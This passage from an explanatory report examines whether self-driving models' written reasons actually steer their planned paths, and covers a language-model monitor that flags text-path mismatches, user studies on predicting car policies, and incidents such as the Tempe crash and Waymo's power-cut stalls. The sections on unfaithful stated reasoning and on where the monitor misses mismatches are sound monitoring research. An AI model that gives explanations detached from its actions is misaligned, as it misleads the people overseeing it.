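Manalu and colleagues also erased objects from the images. They looked for scenes where a model's text named one removable object as relevant to its decision, then used an image-editing model to remove the object along with its shadows and reflections. They discarded a scene if signs of the object remained, such as the glow of a removed car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

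The new text never treated the erased object as still there, so the text seems to depend on what the cameras show. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described nudging right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet the two paths were nearly the same. The researchers looked at every case but don't report how often this happened.

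When the text and the path change together, it's hard to tell whether one caused the other. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that its path changed 5.3 times as much when its stated reason also changed. The text may have changed the path, but a disturbance big enough to change the text would probably change the path too, even in a model where the two are unconnected.

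*CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes changes to a scene in words but leaves the images unchanged. For each scene, its designers label which visible things affect the car now, which could soon affect it, and which don't matter. At a junction, a green light might be in the first group, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb in the second and a parked car in the third. A model then answers questions such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. 1,000 of these altered situations also have a reference path, so the designers can check whether the model's path changes as its answer implies.

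The best of the 13 models got 70.6% of the questions right, and four did worse than guessing. When the premise was altered, most models' paths either changed too much or stayed close to the original. The designers found no statistical correlation between how well models answered and how accurate their paths were. But with only 13 models, a correlation would have to be around 0.6 to reach statistical significance, so there could still be a moderate one.

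The paths that stayed the same in *CausalDriveBench* when the premise changed do not necessarily contradict the effect Manalu and colleagues found in Alpamayo-1.5, because the tests differ in several ways. Manalu and colleagues replace a decision that the model has just written, whereas *CausalDriveBench* presents a hypothetical that the model has to understand and apply before its path can change.

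The measures differ too. Suppose the reference path ends 10 m short of the model's original path. If the model's new path ends 2 m shorter than the original, Manalu and colleagues would count a 2 m effect, while an error measured at the end of the path would still be 8 m. If the new path ends 2 m longer, they would again count 2 m, but the error would rise to 12 m.

The inputs may also affect the results. The *CausalDriveBench* scenes come from nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, whereas Manalu and colleagues tested the Alpamayo models on NVIDIA data in the models' usual format. A model may plan poorly from unfamiliar inputs for reasons unrelated to its text. The reference paths are another source of error, because a language model and a set of programs produced them and nobody drove them.

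### Text that matches the path without steering it

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited text describes their paths. In scenes where the text called for a move left or right, they looked at which side the path ended on.

| Model | Text and path on the same side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
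| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA also matched in 66 of 74 scenes from the NVIDIA data, while the Alpamayo models did no better than chance. AutoVLA's text describes its path well, but editing the decision in the text barely moves the path. Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence on the path but seems useless for telling left from right.

AutoVLA's text and path probably match because both follow the driving instruction it receives as an input. If the instruction is to turn left, the network can write "turn left" and plan a left turn without the text or the path affecting the other. The 7 m gap suggests that many of these moves were full turns, which an instruction would largely determine.

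Bends in the road may be hiding whether the written reason steers the car in the Alpamayo models. At 15 m/s, a car covers 96 m in 6.4 seconds. On a bend with a radius of one kilometre, which most drivers would hardly notice, that puts it 4.6 m to one side of its original heading. A nudge of half a metre the other way would not change which side the path ends on. A car that moves over to pass a bin and then returns to the middle of its lane would also look, from where its path ends, as if it had never moved over.

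Yu and colleagues give a real example from Alpamayo-1.5 in which the text was "nudge left" because of a bin in the lane. The path ended 6.58 m to the right because the road bent that way. Measured from the middle of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left, so the text was correct.

Annotators also compared 100 of the model's paths with its text, using video and other information about each scene, and judged that 74 matched. This suggests that the coin-toss figure is a poor guide to how well the text describes the path in general. It doesn't show that the left-right result is wrong, because the researchers had already removed text that misdescribed the scene, and many of the cases involved keeping a lane or following a car.

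The text may help someone predict what the car will do even if it doesn't cause the car to do it. Other drivers use a car's indicator to predict a turn, even though it doesn't turn the wheels, because the same person operates both. AutoVLA's text could be useful in the same way. A reader who expected the car to go to the stated side would have been right in 93% of the DriveLM scenes.

The text may stop matching the path in a new situation if whatever links them no longer holds. If both follow the route instruction, they could disagree where the car can't follow it, such as when roadworks block the turn. A reader who already knew the route would also learn little from the text. And an engineer could change what the car does by editing its text only if the text had a causal effect on the path.

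### Making the path follow the stated decision

In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) tried to make a model's stated decision affect how the car drives. They started from MindDrive, a model that outputs a decision about speed and uses it to choose one of seven candidate paths. The choice hardly mattered because the paths were so similar, with endpoints only 0.51 m apart on average. In simulation, MindDrive's stated decision contradicted its planned path in 83.5% of frames. In one case, it repeatedly output a decision to keep a slow or moderate speed while planning to accelerate, and the car hit a pedestrian.

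The Commit2Drive model outputs one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or speed up) with a target such as "slow to 4 m/s". A simple rule assigns one of the same four decisions to any three-second path. A path counts as stopping if its final speed is under 0.5 m/s. Otherwise, a fall in speed of more than 1 m/s counts as slowing down, a rise of more than 1 m/s counts as speeding up, and anything else counts as keeping speed.

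As with written reasons, a planner can learn to ignore the stated decision if the scene alone predicts the path. The training data come from a simulator where an expert program drove, and each scene shows only that program's decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore create several versions of each scene, keeping the program's route but changing the speed along it. For a car at 10 m/s, one version keeps that speed, another slows to 7 m/s, a third speeds up to 11.5 m/s and a fourth stops. They discard any version in which the car would hit something or break certain traffic rules, such as by keeping its speed towards a nearby red light. The planner trains on the remaining versions. Since the scene is the same in each, the planner has to use the stated decision to determine which path to produce.

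The stated decision contradicted the planned path in 1.8% of frames, on a test of only ten routes. When the researchers forced a different decision, the path followed it in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. The alternative versions seem to be the most important part of the method, because training only on the expert program's decisions raised the rate of contradictions from 2% to 25%.

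The planner receives the decision through a separate lookup that doesn't depend on the language model. A hand-written rule, such as "stop or slow down at a red light", can therefore supply the decision instead, without retraining. Adding two such rules lowered the driving score on the ten routes slightly, from 53.09 to 51.57.

Like NVIDIA's agreement reward, the method covers only the decision, not the stated cause. It also covers only speed, and the rule that checks it can miss large changes in speed. If a car at 10 m/s brakes to 4 m/s and gets back to 9.5 m/s within three seconds, the rule counts this as keeping speed.

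Replanning at every step is a bigger problem for anyone trying to predict the car. In 52.4% of frames, the stated decision differed from what the car did over the next three seconds, compared with 69.6% for MindDrive. The stated decisions of SimLingo, another driving model, contradicted its plan in 49.3% of frames but its actual motion in only 21.0%, so agreement with the plan is a poor guide to agreement with what the car does. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

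### Checking text against the path as the car drives

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and raise an alarm when its text and path disagree. A simple program could do this for Commit2Drive's four decisions. Yu and colleagues tried this approach with Alpamayo-1.5, which writes ordinary sentences such as "nudge left" or "keep distance".

Their monitor uses a separate language model to score, from 1 to 5, how well the text agrees with the planned path. A score of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm. The path lists the car's position, speed and acceleration about every 0.8 seconds. An improved version uses a detailed map to find the lane that best fits the path, and adds the car's distance from the middle of that lane. This lets the language model tell a lane change from a bend in the road.

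The researchers tested this on the 100 cases that people had checked, 26 of which were real mismatches. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the basic monitor caught 18 mismatches and wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 matching cases. The version with lane positions caught 21 and wrongly flagged 4. A simpler program that matched phrases to movements caught 9 and wrongly flagged 13.

Some of the remaining mistakes came from missing information. The judge is given the car's own movements but not the gap to the car ahead, so it cannot determine whether the path fits "keep distance". Other mistakes came from interpreting the text too literally. For example, a smaller judge rejected "stop" because the car was still moving at a few centimetres per second.

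Mismatched paths were also unsafe more often. Annotators judged seven of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching ones. The lane-aware monitor flagged all seven, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths, mostly because they did differ from the text. At that rate, a car making ten safe plans a second would get about two alarms a second. The rate in ordinary driving could be quite different, since the researchers chose scenes for variety. They also give no response time for Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge, because they ran it through a batch service, so it's unclear whether it could keep up with the car's planning.

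An alarm also doesn't show whether the text or the path is wrong. Zhang and colleagues examined MindDrive's contradictions on recorded drives and found that the text was wrong in 71% and the path in 13%. A car that braked at every alarm would often abandon a good path because the text was wrong.

The monitor's results also depend on the text describing the scene correctly. Yu and colleagues started with 150 cases and set aside 50 whose text was unreliable, usually because it described something that wasn't there. Text about lane changes was reliable in only 16 of 42 cases. On the road, nobody would remove such cases before the monitor checked them. If the text is "nudge left to overtake" and a car is oncoming in the other lane, a path that follows the text is dangerous, but the monitor won't flag it.

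## How well people who read the rules predict the car

Most of the tests so far used programs to compare a rule or a written reason with what the car did. A passenger or inspector has to make that comparison without a program, and can misread even a rule that describes the car's behaviour perfectly. Several research groups have tested people's understanding by giving them a policy's rules and asking what the policy would do.

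### Working out an action from numbers

In the 2023 version of their work, Paleja and colleagues ran a study with 34 people, whose average age was 25, using policies from the multi-lane ring road and Interstate 94. Each participant worked with a tree diagram, a paragraph of text and a neural network. The paragraph contained the same kind of rules as the tree, with a sub-paragraph for each leaf giving the conditions for reaching it and the resulting action. The network must have been small, since nobody could work through the largest one's 71,426 parameters by hand.

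For each of the three, participants received three sets of input values and calculated the car's acceleration and lane change each time, so the top score was six. They also filled in a 13-item questionnaire about how interpretable they found each one. Some participants saw a picture of the traffic as well as the numbers.

The table lists the researchers' six hypotheses. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none.

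| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| People calculate actions more accurately from the tree and paragraph than from the network | Supported (p < 0.05) |
| They also do it faster | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| They rate the tree and paragraph as more interpretable | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Practice helps more with the tree than with the network | Not supported |
| A picture of the traffic makes the policies more interpretable | Not supported |
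| The higher ratings for the tree and paragraph don't depend on the road | Supported |

The tree and the paragraph did about equally well on accuracy, time and ratings. The advantage over the network therefore seems to come from the if-then rules themselves, and drawing them as a diagram makes little difference.

The two negative results are harder to interpret. Participants were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt, perhaps because they tired later, or because the first questions came from early in the drive, when there were fewer cars around, and may have been easier. The picture slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps by distracting people from the numbers, which are all the calculation needs. The 34 participants were split between two roads, with and without the picture, so each group had only eight or nine people and the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

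Silva and colleagues ran a smaller study of this kind in 2020, with 15 people and policies for balancing a pole on a cart. Each participant used a tree, a decision list (a tree in which every test either gives an action or leads to the next test) and a network, and predicted each one's action in five situations. They rated the tree and the list as more usable and interpretable than the network, and finished faster with them. The researchers analysed the ratings and times, but not how many predictions were right.

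The network in that study was easier to use than a real one, because Silva and colleagues had simplified its weights to spare participants some arithmetic. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

Both studies show that people find it easier to follow a few comparisons than to calculate a network's output. But a participant could get every answer right without knowing what the car was doing.

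### Predicting a simulated motorway car

In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) used a task closer to what a passenger does. They recruited 231 people online and showed them a one-minute video of a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. Participants then watched four eight-second clips. After each clip, they chose the car's next actions from five options, including "none of the above", and rated their confidence.

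They then answered the same questions again, this time with a description of the car's policy. Each person received one of four formats:

- a decision tree
- text generated from the tree with a template
- a simplified version of that text, with indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

All four formats expressed the same policy, but some helped people much more than others. The researchers estimate that people with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the template text.

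However, people rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program. They also found the program harder to use than the other three formats, and one participant called it "functionally useless". A company that chose the format passengers said they preferred would probably have picked one that made the car harder to predict. Ratings of trust didn't differ significantly between formats.

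The researchers also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

score = Σ c₂δ₂ − Σ c₁δ₁.

Each sum runs over the four questions, where 1 marks the first attempt and 2 marks the attempt with the explanation. The value of δ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence, from 0.2 to 1. On this measure, the tree scored 2.5 points higher than the simplified text, and the program scored 1.4 points higher than the text.

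But the score can go up without any improvement in prediction. If someone gets three of the four questions right both times and their confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.8, their score rises from 0.8 to 1.6. This matters little for the tree, which also led to more right answers. For the program, the researchers report an advantage only on the combined score, so part of that advantage may come from higher confidence.

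The study can rank the formats, but it can't show how much any of them helped, because no group tried again without an explanation. Everyone had already seen the clips by the second attempt, so any improvement could have come from reading the rules, seeing the clips again, or both.

The study also varied the introductory video, in which the car either reached the finish or crashed. The same policy drove the car in both versions. People who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the system, but seeing it did not significantly affect their prediction scores.

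### Experience with computer science

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues had already reported this experiment in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2022). Both papers have the same number of participants and the same estimates, so they count as one study.

Both papers report that experience with computer science affected which format worked best. The simplified text worked relatively better for people with little experience than for experienced people. People with more experience also had a weaker preference for text over the program, probably because programmers are familiar with if-else statements.

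This finding is plausible but shaky. Only 46 of the 231 participants, about 12 per format, reported any experience with computer science. Experience changed the estimated difference between the tree and simplified text by 2.2 points, nearly as much as the tree's 2.5-point advantage. If the tree hardly helped beginners, it's hard to see how it could have had such a large advantage when four in five participants were beginners. The 2.5 points may apply only to people with a particular level of experience, in which case the average advantage could be quite different.

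### How large a tree people can read

The motorway study used a small tree, which Tambwekar and colleagues took from a collection of trees that people had written by filling in a form with 15 boxes. People who predict a car well from a tree of that size may do much worse with one as large as the 769-node tree that VIPER needed for perfect play in Pong.

A tree's size matters more to someone checking the whole policy than to someone predicting one action. Working out one action from the ten-level tree described earlier takes only ten tests, but an inspector who wants to know everything the car might do has to read all 1,023, or about 25 pages at 40 tests a page. The 46-parameter network from the Interstate 94 tests would fit in a short paragraph, so the inspector might reasonably prefer it, although its numbers would be no easier to interpret than the Mountain Car formulas. Paleja and colleagues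 suggest that experts could still study a large tree one region at a time.

User studies are expensive, so researchers would like to estimate readability without them. Kohler and colleagues use two proxies, the time a computer takes to produce one action and the policy's size in bytes. They first rewrite every policy as a plain Python program that performs one operation at a time, roughly as a person would, because otherwise the measurements mostly reflect how well the software is optimised. Before the rewriting, policies of the same type got nearly the same measurements even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

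After the rewriting, trees took less time per action than networks, but some networks were smaller than trees with similar numbers of parameters. The first result fits earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations, and the second fits Lipton's point about deep trees and compact networks. Kohler and colleagues tested no new participants, so the support for their proxies comes from agreement with these general patterns. They also found that the number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a successful policy could be, which is discouraging for driving.

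The proxies seem useful for sorting through thousands of policies and discarding those that nobody could work through by hand. They are much less useful for deciding which of two small policies people will understand better. If an engineer renames an input from "gap_to_car_ahead" to "x7", the program runs just as fast and takes up fewer bytes, so it scores as slightly more readable even though people will find it much harder to read. The proxies also can't explain why people in the motorway study predicted the car better from one presentation of a policy than from another.

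### Spotting a model's mistakes

The best evidence, which comes from house prices rather than driving, goes against the idea that people who can predict what a policy will do are better at noticing when it is about to do something wrong. That idea is a large part of the case for showing people the rules.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model, a formula that multiplied each input by a number and added the results. One version used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the flats, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how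 the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then saw twelve new ones. For each new flat, participants who were given a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best. People who saw the eight-input formula guessed worst, even worse than those who saw no formula. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 people.

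So people predicted the model less accurately with a complete and accurate description of it than with practice alone. The formula had only eight terms, fewer than some of the leaf formulas in the driving trees.

The last flat was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the model's price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed its cause. For a slightly less odd flat with two bathrooms, people moved about equally far from the model's price whether or not they saw the formula.

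Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the flat itself, and their later experiments support this. When participants estimated the prices before they knew about the model, those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that a flat was unusual, seeing the formula was essentially no longer a disadvantage.

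The same thing could happen with a driving policy. Suppose a car's rule is to overtake any vehicle that has been stationary for ten seconds if the next lane is clear. An inspector checks the timer and the lane in a series of scenes and correctly predicts that the car will overtake in each. In one scene, the stationary vehicle is a school bus with children getting off. The inspector may still not notice that overtaking it is dangerous, because the rule directs attention to the timer and the lane.

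Inspectors could guard against this by writing down, before they look at the rule, what a careful driver would do. They may also be less prone to it than the participants in these experiments, who were members of the public with no training in reading models. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that someone who can apply a rule will also notice where it is wrong.

### Watching chosen examples of driving

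People can also learn to predict a car by watching it. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tried to speed this up by choosing which examples people see.

The simulated car rates each possible trajectory on five measures, such as closeness to another car, acceleration and distance from its goal. It multiplies each measure by a fixed weight and chooses the trajectory with the best total. The weights determine whether it drives cautiously or aggressively. Viewers never see the weights, so they have to form an impression of them from the driving.

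On an empty road, a cautious car and an aggressive one drive the same way, and a viewer learns nothing. If another car is in the lane that the car wants to join, the aggressive one may speed up and merge in front while the cautious one drops in behind. The researchers' program looks for revealing scenes like this among 21,216 possibilities. It represents a viewer's belief about the weights θ, after examples ξ₁ to ξₙ, as

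P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ).

In the version that worked best, an example rules out a set of weights if a car with those weights would have taken a path more than a chosen average distance from the one in the example. The remaining sets are equally likely. Suppose there are 100 possible sets. If the first example rules out 60, the viewer's belief in the right one rises from 1% to 2.5%. If the second rules out another 30, it rises to 10%. The program keeps adding the example that raises this belief most, up to ten examples.

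A perfect observer would need only one example, because every wrong set of weights would produce a path at least slightly different from the car's. People can't see such small differences. Huang and colleagues tested six ways of choosing examples on 161 people, who then picked the car's trajectory from four options in each of six new traffic scenes. The researchers scored both the choices and people's confidence in them. The best method, which allowed for people's limited ability to see differences, taught them significantly better than the one designed for a perfect observer.

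The number of examples people saw had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the car's behaviour (r = 0.03). Seeing both things the car might do in a given type of situation mattered much more. People who had seen it merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all.

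Huang and colleagues noticed this pattern only after looking at their results, so they ran another experiment in which the program's examples also covered both options in each type of situation. These examples beat randomly chosen drives, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers acknowledge that they had made several comparisons. The exact method may therefore not be much better than random examples. The finding about one-sided experience seems more robust. A commuter who has ridden for months in a car that always merged in front may be very confident that it will do so again, and be surprised when it brakes and drops behind.

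A written rule such as "Merge in front if the gap is over 12 m, otherwise merge behind" gives both options and the boundary between them. Someone watching examples of the car merging would need several on each side of 12 m to work out the boundary, and might not realise that the decision depended on the gap. But examples show things the rule leaves out, such as how sharply the car brakes when it drops behind.

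None of these experiments directly compares reading rules with watching the car. Huang and colleagues had no group that read rules, and everyone in the motorway study had watched the car before reading anything. Their scores also come from different questions, so they should not be compared. Combining rules and video may work better than either alone, and one participant in the motorway study asked for something like this, with animations on the original video to show the rules.

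### Anticipating a car in traffic

The studies by Paleja and colleagues and by Silva and colleagues tested people only on calculating an action from a list of inputs. A passenger or pedestrian would also have to notice which vehicle matters, judge its distance and speed by eye, remember the rule that applies and work out where the car will go, often within a second or two.

The motorway study and Huang and colleagues' experiments come closer, because people saw moving traffic and predicted several seconds of driving. But the participants sat at a computer and chose from a short list, which makes the task easier by telling people which possibilities to consider. A passenger who never imagined that the car might brake for an empty pick-up area could still have picked "brake" from five options.

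Some recent studies put people in more realistic situations but don't measure how well they predict the car. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), 206 people saw images of a drive from behind the dashboard, with either a lot or a little information from the car. At one point another car merged unsafely, or their own car slowed down for no apparent reason, and they chose whether to take over. They also answered questions about trust and comfort. But we can't tell from that choice what they expected the car to do, because someone might leave it alone either because they know it will brake or because they trust it without knowing what it will do.

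*What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) describes a laboratory study in which people went through six driving scenarios. Some could question the car about its decisions, and everyone took a comprehension quiz after each scenario. The quiz tests understanding more directly than a question about trust does, but someone who understands why the car stopped in one scenario may still fail to predict its next stop.

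*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) examines how errors in a car's explanations affect people's comfort and their willingness to rely on the car. The participants watched simulated drives online, and according to the paper, people might behave differently in a real car, where a mistake could injure them. The same caution applies to every experiment in this section. Participants in the online studies of CW-Net did predict a car's behaviour, including during surprising events, but they saw concept values instead of rules.

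A direct test of readable rules would use recordings from inside the car and stop each one shortly before the car acts. Three groups would have a few seconds to describe in their own words what the car will do next: people who had studied the rules, people who had only watched the car drive, and people who had done neither. Some recordings would need to stop just before the car does something most drivers wouldn't. In ordinary traffic, people can predict a car quite well by assuming that it drives as they would, so the rules have little chance to help.

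## From a known rule to behaviour on the road

People can fully understand the exact rule that governs a car and still mispredict what the car will do. The rule only gives an action for a given set of inputs. What happens on the road also depends on what the car measures, which other software or people can override the rule, how other road users move, and whether the rule's author anticipated the situation.

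### Errors near a threshold

Under the earlier rule, the car brakes if the gap ahead is under 20 m and closing. Suppose the true gap is 20.5 m and shrinking so slowly that it barely changes over the next second. Someone who knows the rule and the true gap will predict that the car won't brake yet. But the car acts on its measurement of the gap. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 m, the reading falls below 20 m whenever the error is below −0.5 m, which happens in 31% of frames.

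If the car takes ten readings a second and the errors are independent, the chance that it brakes at least once in the next second is

1 − 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.975.

So the prediction will be wrong 97.5% of the time, even though the car follows the rule exactly.

Errors in real sensors often persist. For example, a sensor may misread the back of an unusual trailer in the same way each time. In the extreme case, the error stays the same for all ten frames, so the car has a 31% chance of braking for the whole second and otherwise doesn't brake at all. The average amount of braking is the same as with independent errors, but a passenger would feel either steady braking or none, instead of a series of short jabs.

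Engineers can smooth the readings by averaging the last ten. If the errors are independent, this lowers the standard deviation from 1 m to 0.32 m, and the chance that the average falls below 20 m drops from 31% to about 6%. Averaging does not reduce a constant error. It also adds a delay, because the ten readings are on average 0.45 seconds old. If the gap is shrinking at 5 m/s, the average is 2.25 m too large, so the car starts braking at a true gap of 17.75 m. Someone who knew the rule but not about the averaging would expect it to brake at 20 m.

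The condition "closing" can be even more sensitive to errors. If the car compared two gap readings taken a tenth of a second apart, each with an independent 1 m error, the standard deviation of its closing-speed estimate would be about 14 m/s. Radar can measure speed more directly, so a real car should do much better, but here too the short condition doesn't show the calculation behind it.

### The crash in Tempe

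A car can also get the type of object wrong. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did from the car's records. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

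| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
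| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

Much of this follows from rules that anyone could write down:

- When an object's classification changes, ignore where it was before when predicting its path.
- Assume that an unknown object will stay where it is.
- If avoiding a collision would take unusually hard or sudden braking, hold off braking for one second.

She was walking steadily across the road, so a few seconds of her earlier positions would have shown where she was going. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded those positions and started again. Someone who knew these rules could probably have worked out how the car would respond to the list of classifications above, but it would have been far harder to predict the list itself.

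Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the safety operator could take over. When the second ended, the car couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, so another rule applied, which was to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car was travelling at about 63 km/h when it struck her.

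The wrong predictions probably mattered more than the delay, the most striking of these rules. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within these limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the impact speed only to about 55 km/h. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 47 m away. If the software had predicted then that she would keep crossing, the car could have stopped in about 42 m.

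The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes. Uber also let the car brake as hard as its limits allow when braking can reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it.

### Safeguards, remote helpers and fallbacks

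Uber's system waited one second after it identified a dangerous situation before using the brakes. In many cars, other software or people can also intervene at this stage and change or delay the action a driving rule calls for. They can also make the car look better than its rules, as when a backup system braked for the cyclist on Motional's test track.

Uber's car was a Volvo that came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had deactivated it whenever its own system was driving. Someone who expected the car to react to hazards as that model normally does would have been wrong.

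A power cut in San Francisco showed how a remote helper can affect a car's behaviour. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Many of the cars stopped and blocked the road, although anyone who knew this rule would have expected them to keep moving slowly through the junctions.

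According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car at a dark signal sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. During the power cut, the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited a long time for an answer. Waymo reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, and some cars stayed at junctions until they got an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

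An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 30 remote workers each need 20 seconds per request, so they can answer 90 a minute. If cars send 60 requests a minute, most get an answer quickly. If they send 120, the queue grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes over three minutes to reach a worker. The rules for dark signals and for asking for help are the same in both cases. Cars that block a junction may also confuse the traffic around them and lead other cars to ask for help.

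After a public hearing in March 2026, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled and that people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. Waymo's cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which is probably the better description because one car can stop several times. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2025), filed in the month of the outage, covers 3,067 vehicles, which suggests that Waymo's whole driverless fleet was only about twice as large as the number of stoppages.

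Waymo also says that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Someone using the four-way-stop rule to predict what one car would do at one junction would therefore probably have been right most of the time. The rule was much less useful for predicting whether the streets would stay clear.

Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. This fallback is sensible for one car on a quiet street but works badly when hundreds of cars use it at the same time. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure".

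To predict the next backlog, people outside Waymo would need to know how many remote workers it has for each car, which it declined to disclose at the hearing. Waymo has said that it is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. Someone who learned from the December power cut that the cars wait at dark signals may now be wrong again.

### Jams that no rule mentions

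A car's behaviour also depends on what other road users do, and even very simple rules can combine in surprising ways. In 1992, the physicists Kai Nagel and Michael Schreckenberg published a model of motorway traffic with only four rules. The road is a row of cells, each about 7.5 m long, and a cell is either empty or holds one car. A car's speed is the number of cells it moves in one step, from 0 to 5, and a step represents about a second. In each step, all the cars do the following at the same time:

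1. A car below top speed raises its speed by 1.
2. If its speed is now higher than the number of empty cells ahead, it lowers its speed to that number.
3. With a fixed probability, it lowers its speed by another 1, unless it has already stopped.
4. It moves forward by the number of cells given by its speed.

The random slowdown in rule 3 stands for the small lapses and overreactions of human drivers.

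For a short example, suppose the top speed is 2. Four cars are driving at that speed with two empty cells between neighbouring cars, and car A is in front with a clear road. The only random slowdowns are car A's in step 1 and car B's in step 2. The table gives each car's speed.

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

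In step 2, car B has only one empty cell ahead, so it slows to 1, and the random slowdown then brings it to a stop. Car C runs out of space and stops in step 3, and car D stops in step 4. By then, A and B are back at top speed. If more cars follow at the same spacing, each stops in turn, so the jam moves backwards along the road.

Once there are enough cars, jams form without any accident or narrowing of the road, even though none of the four rules is about jams. When the cars are far apart, the gaps absorb the slowdowns. If car D were a self-driving car that followed the rules without the random slowdown, it would still stop. A passenger who knew its rules perfectly could predict each step by looking at the space ahead, but could not predict the stop in advance without knowing what A and B had done.

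The model is crude, with one lane and cars that can go from 135 km/h to a standstill in a second, which no real car can do. It can show that jams may arise from rules that don't mention them, but a passenger can't use it to predict when a particular car will stop.

Sometimes a car follows its rule as expected, but the outcome also depends on what another person does. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before hitting her (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). She had minor injuries. If that account is right, someone who knew that the car brakes hard for people in its path would have predicted the braking, but could not have known from the rule alone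 whether the car would stop in time.

### Stopped school buses

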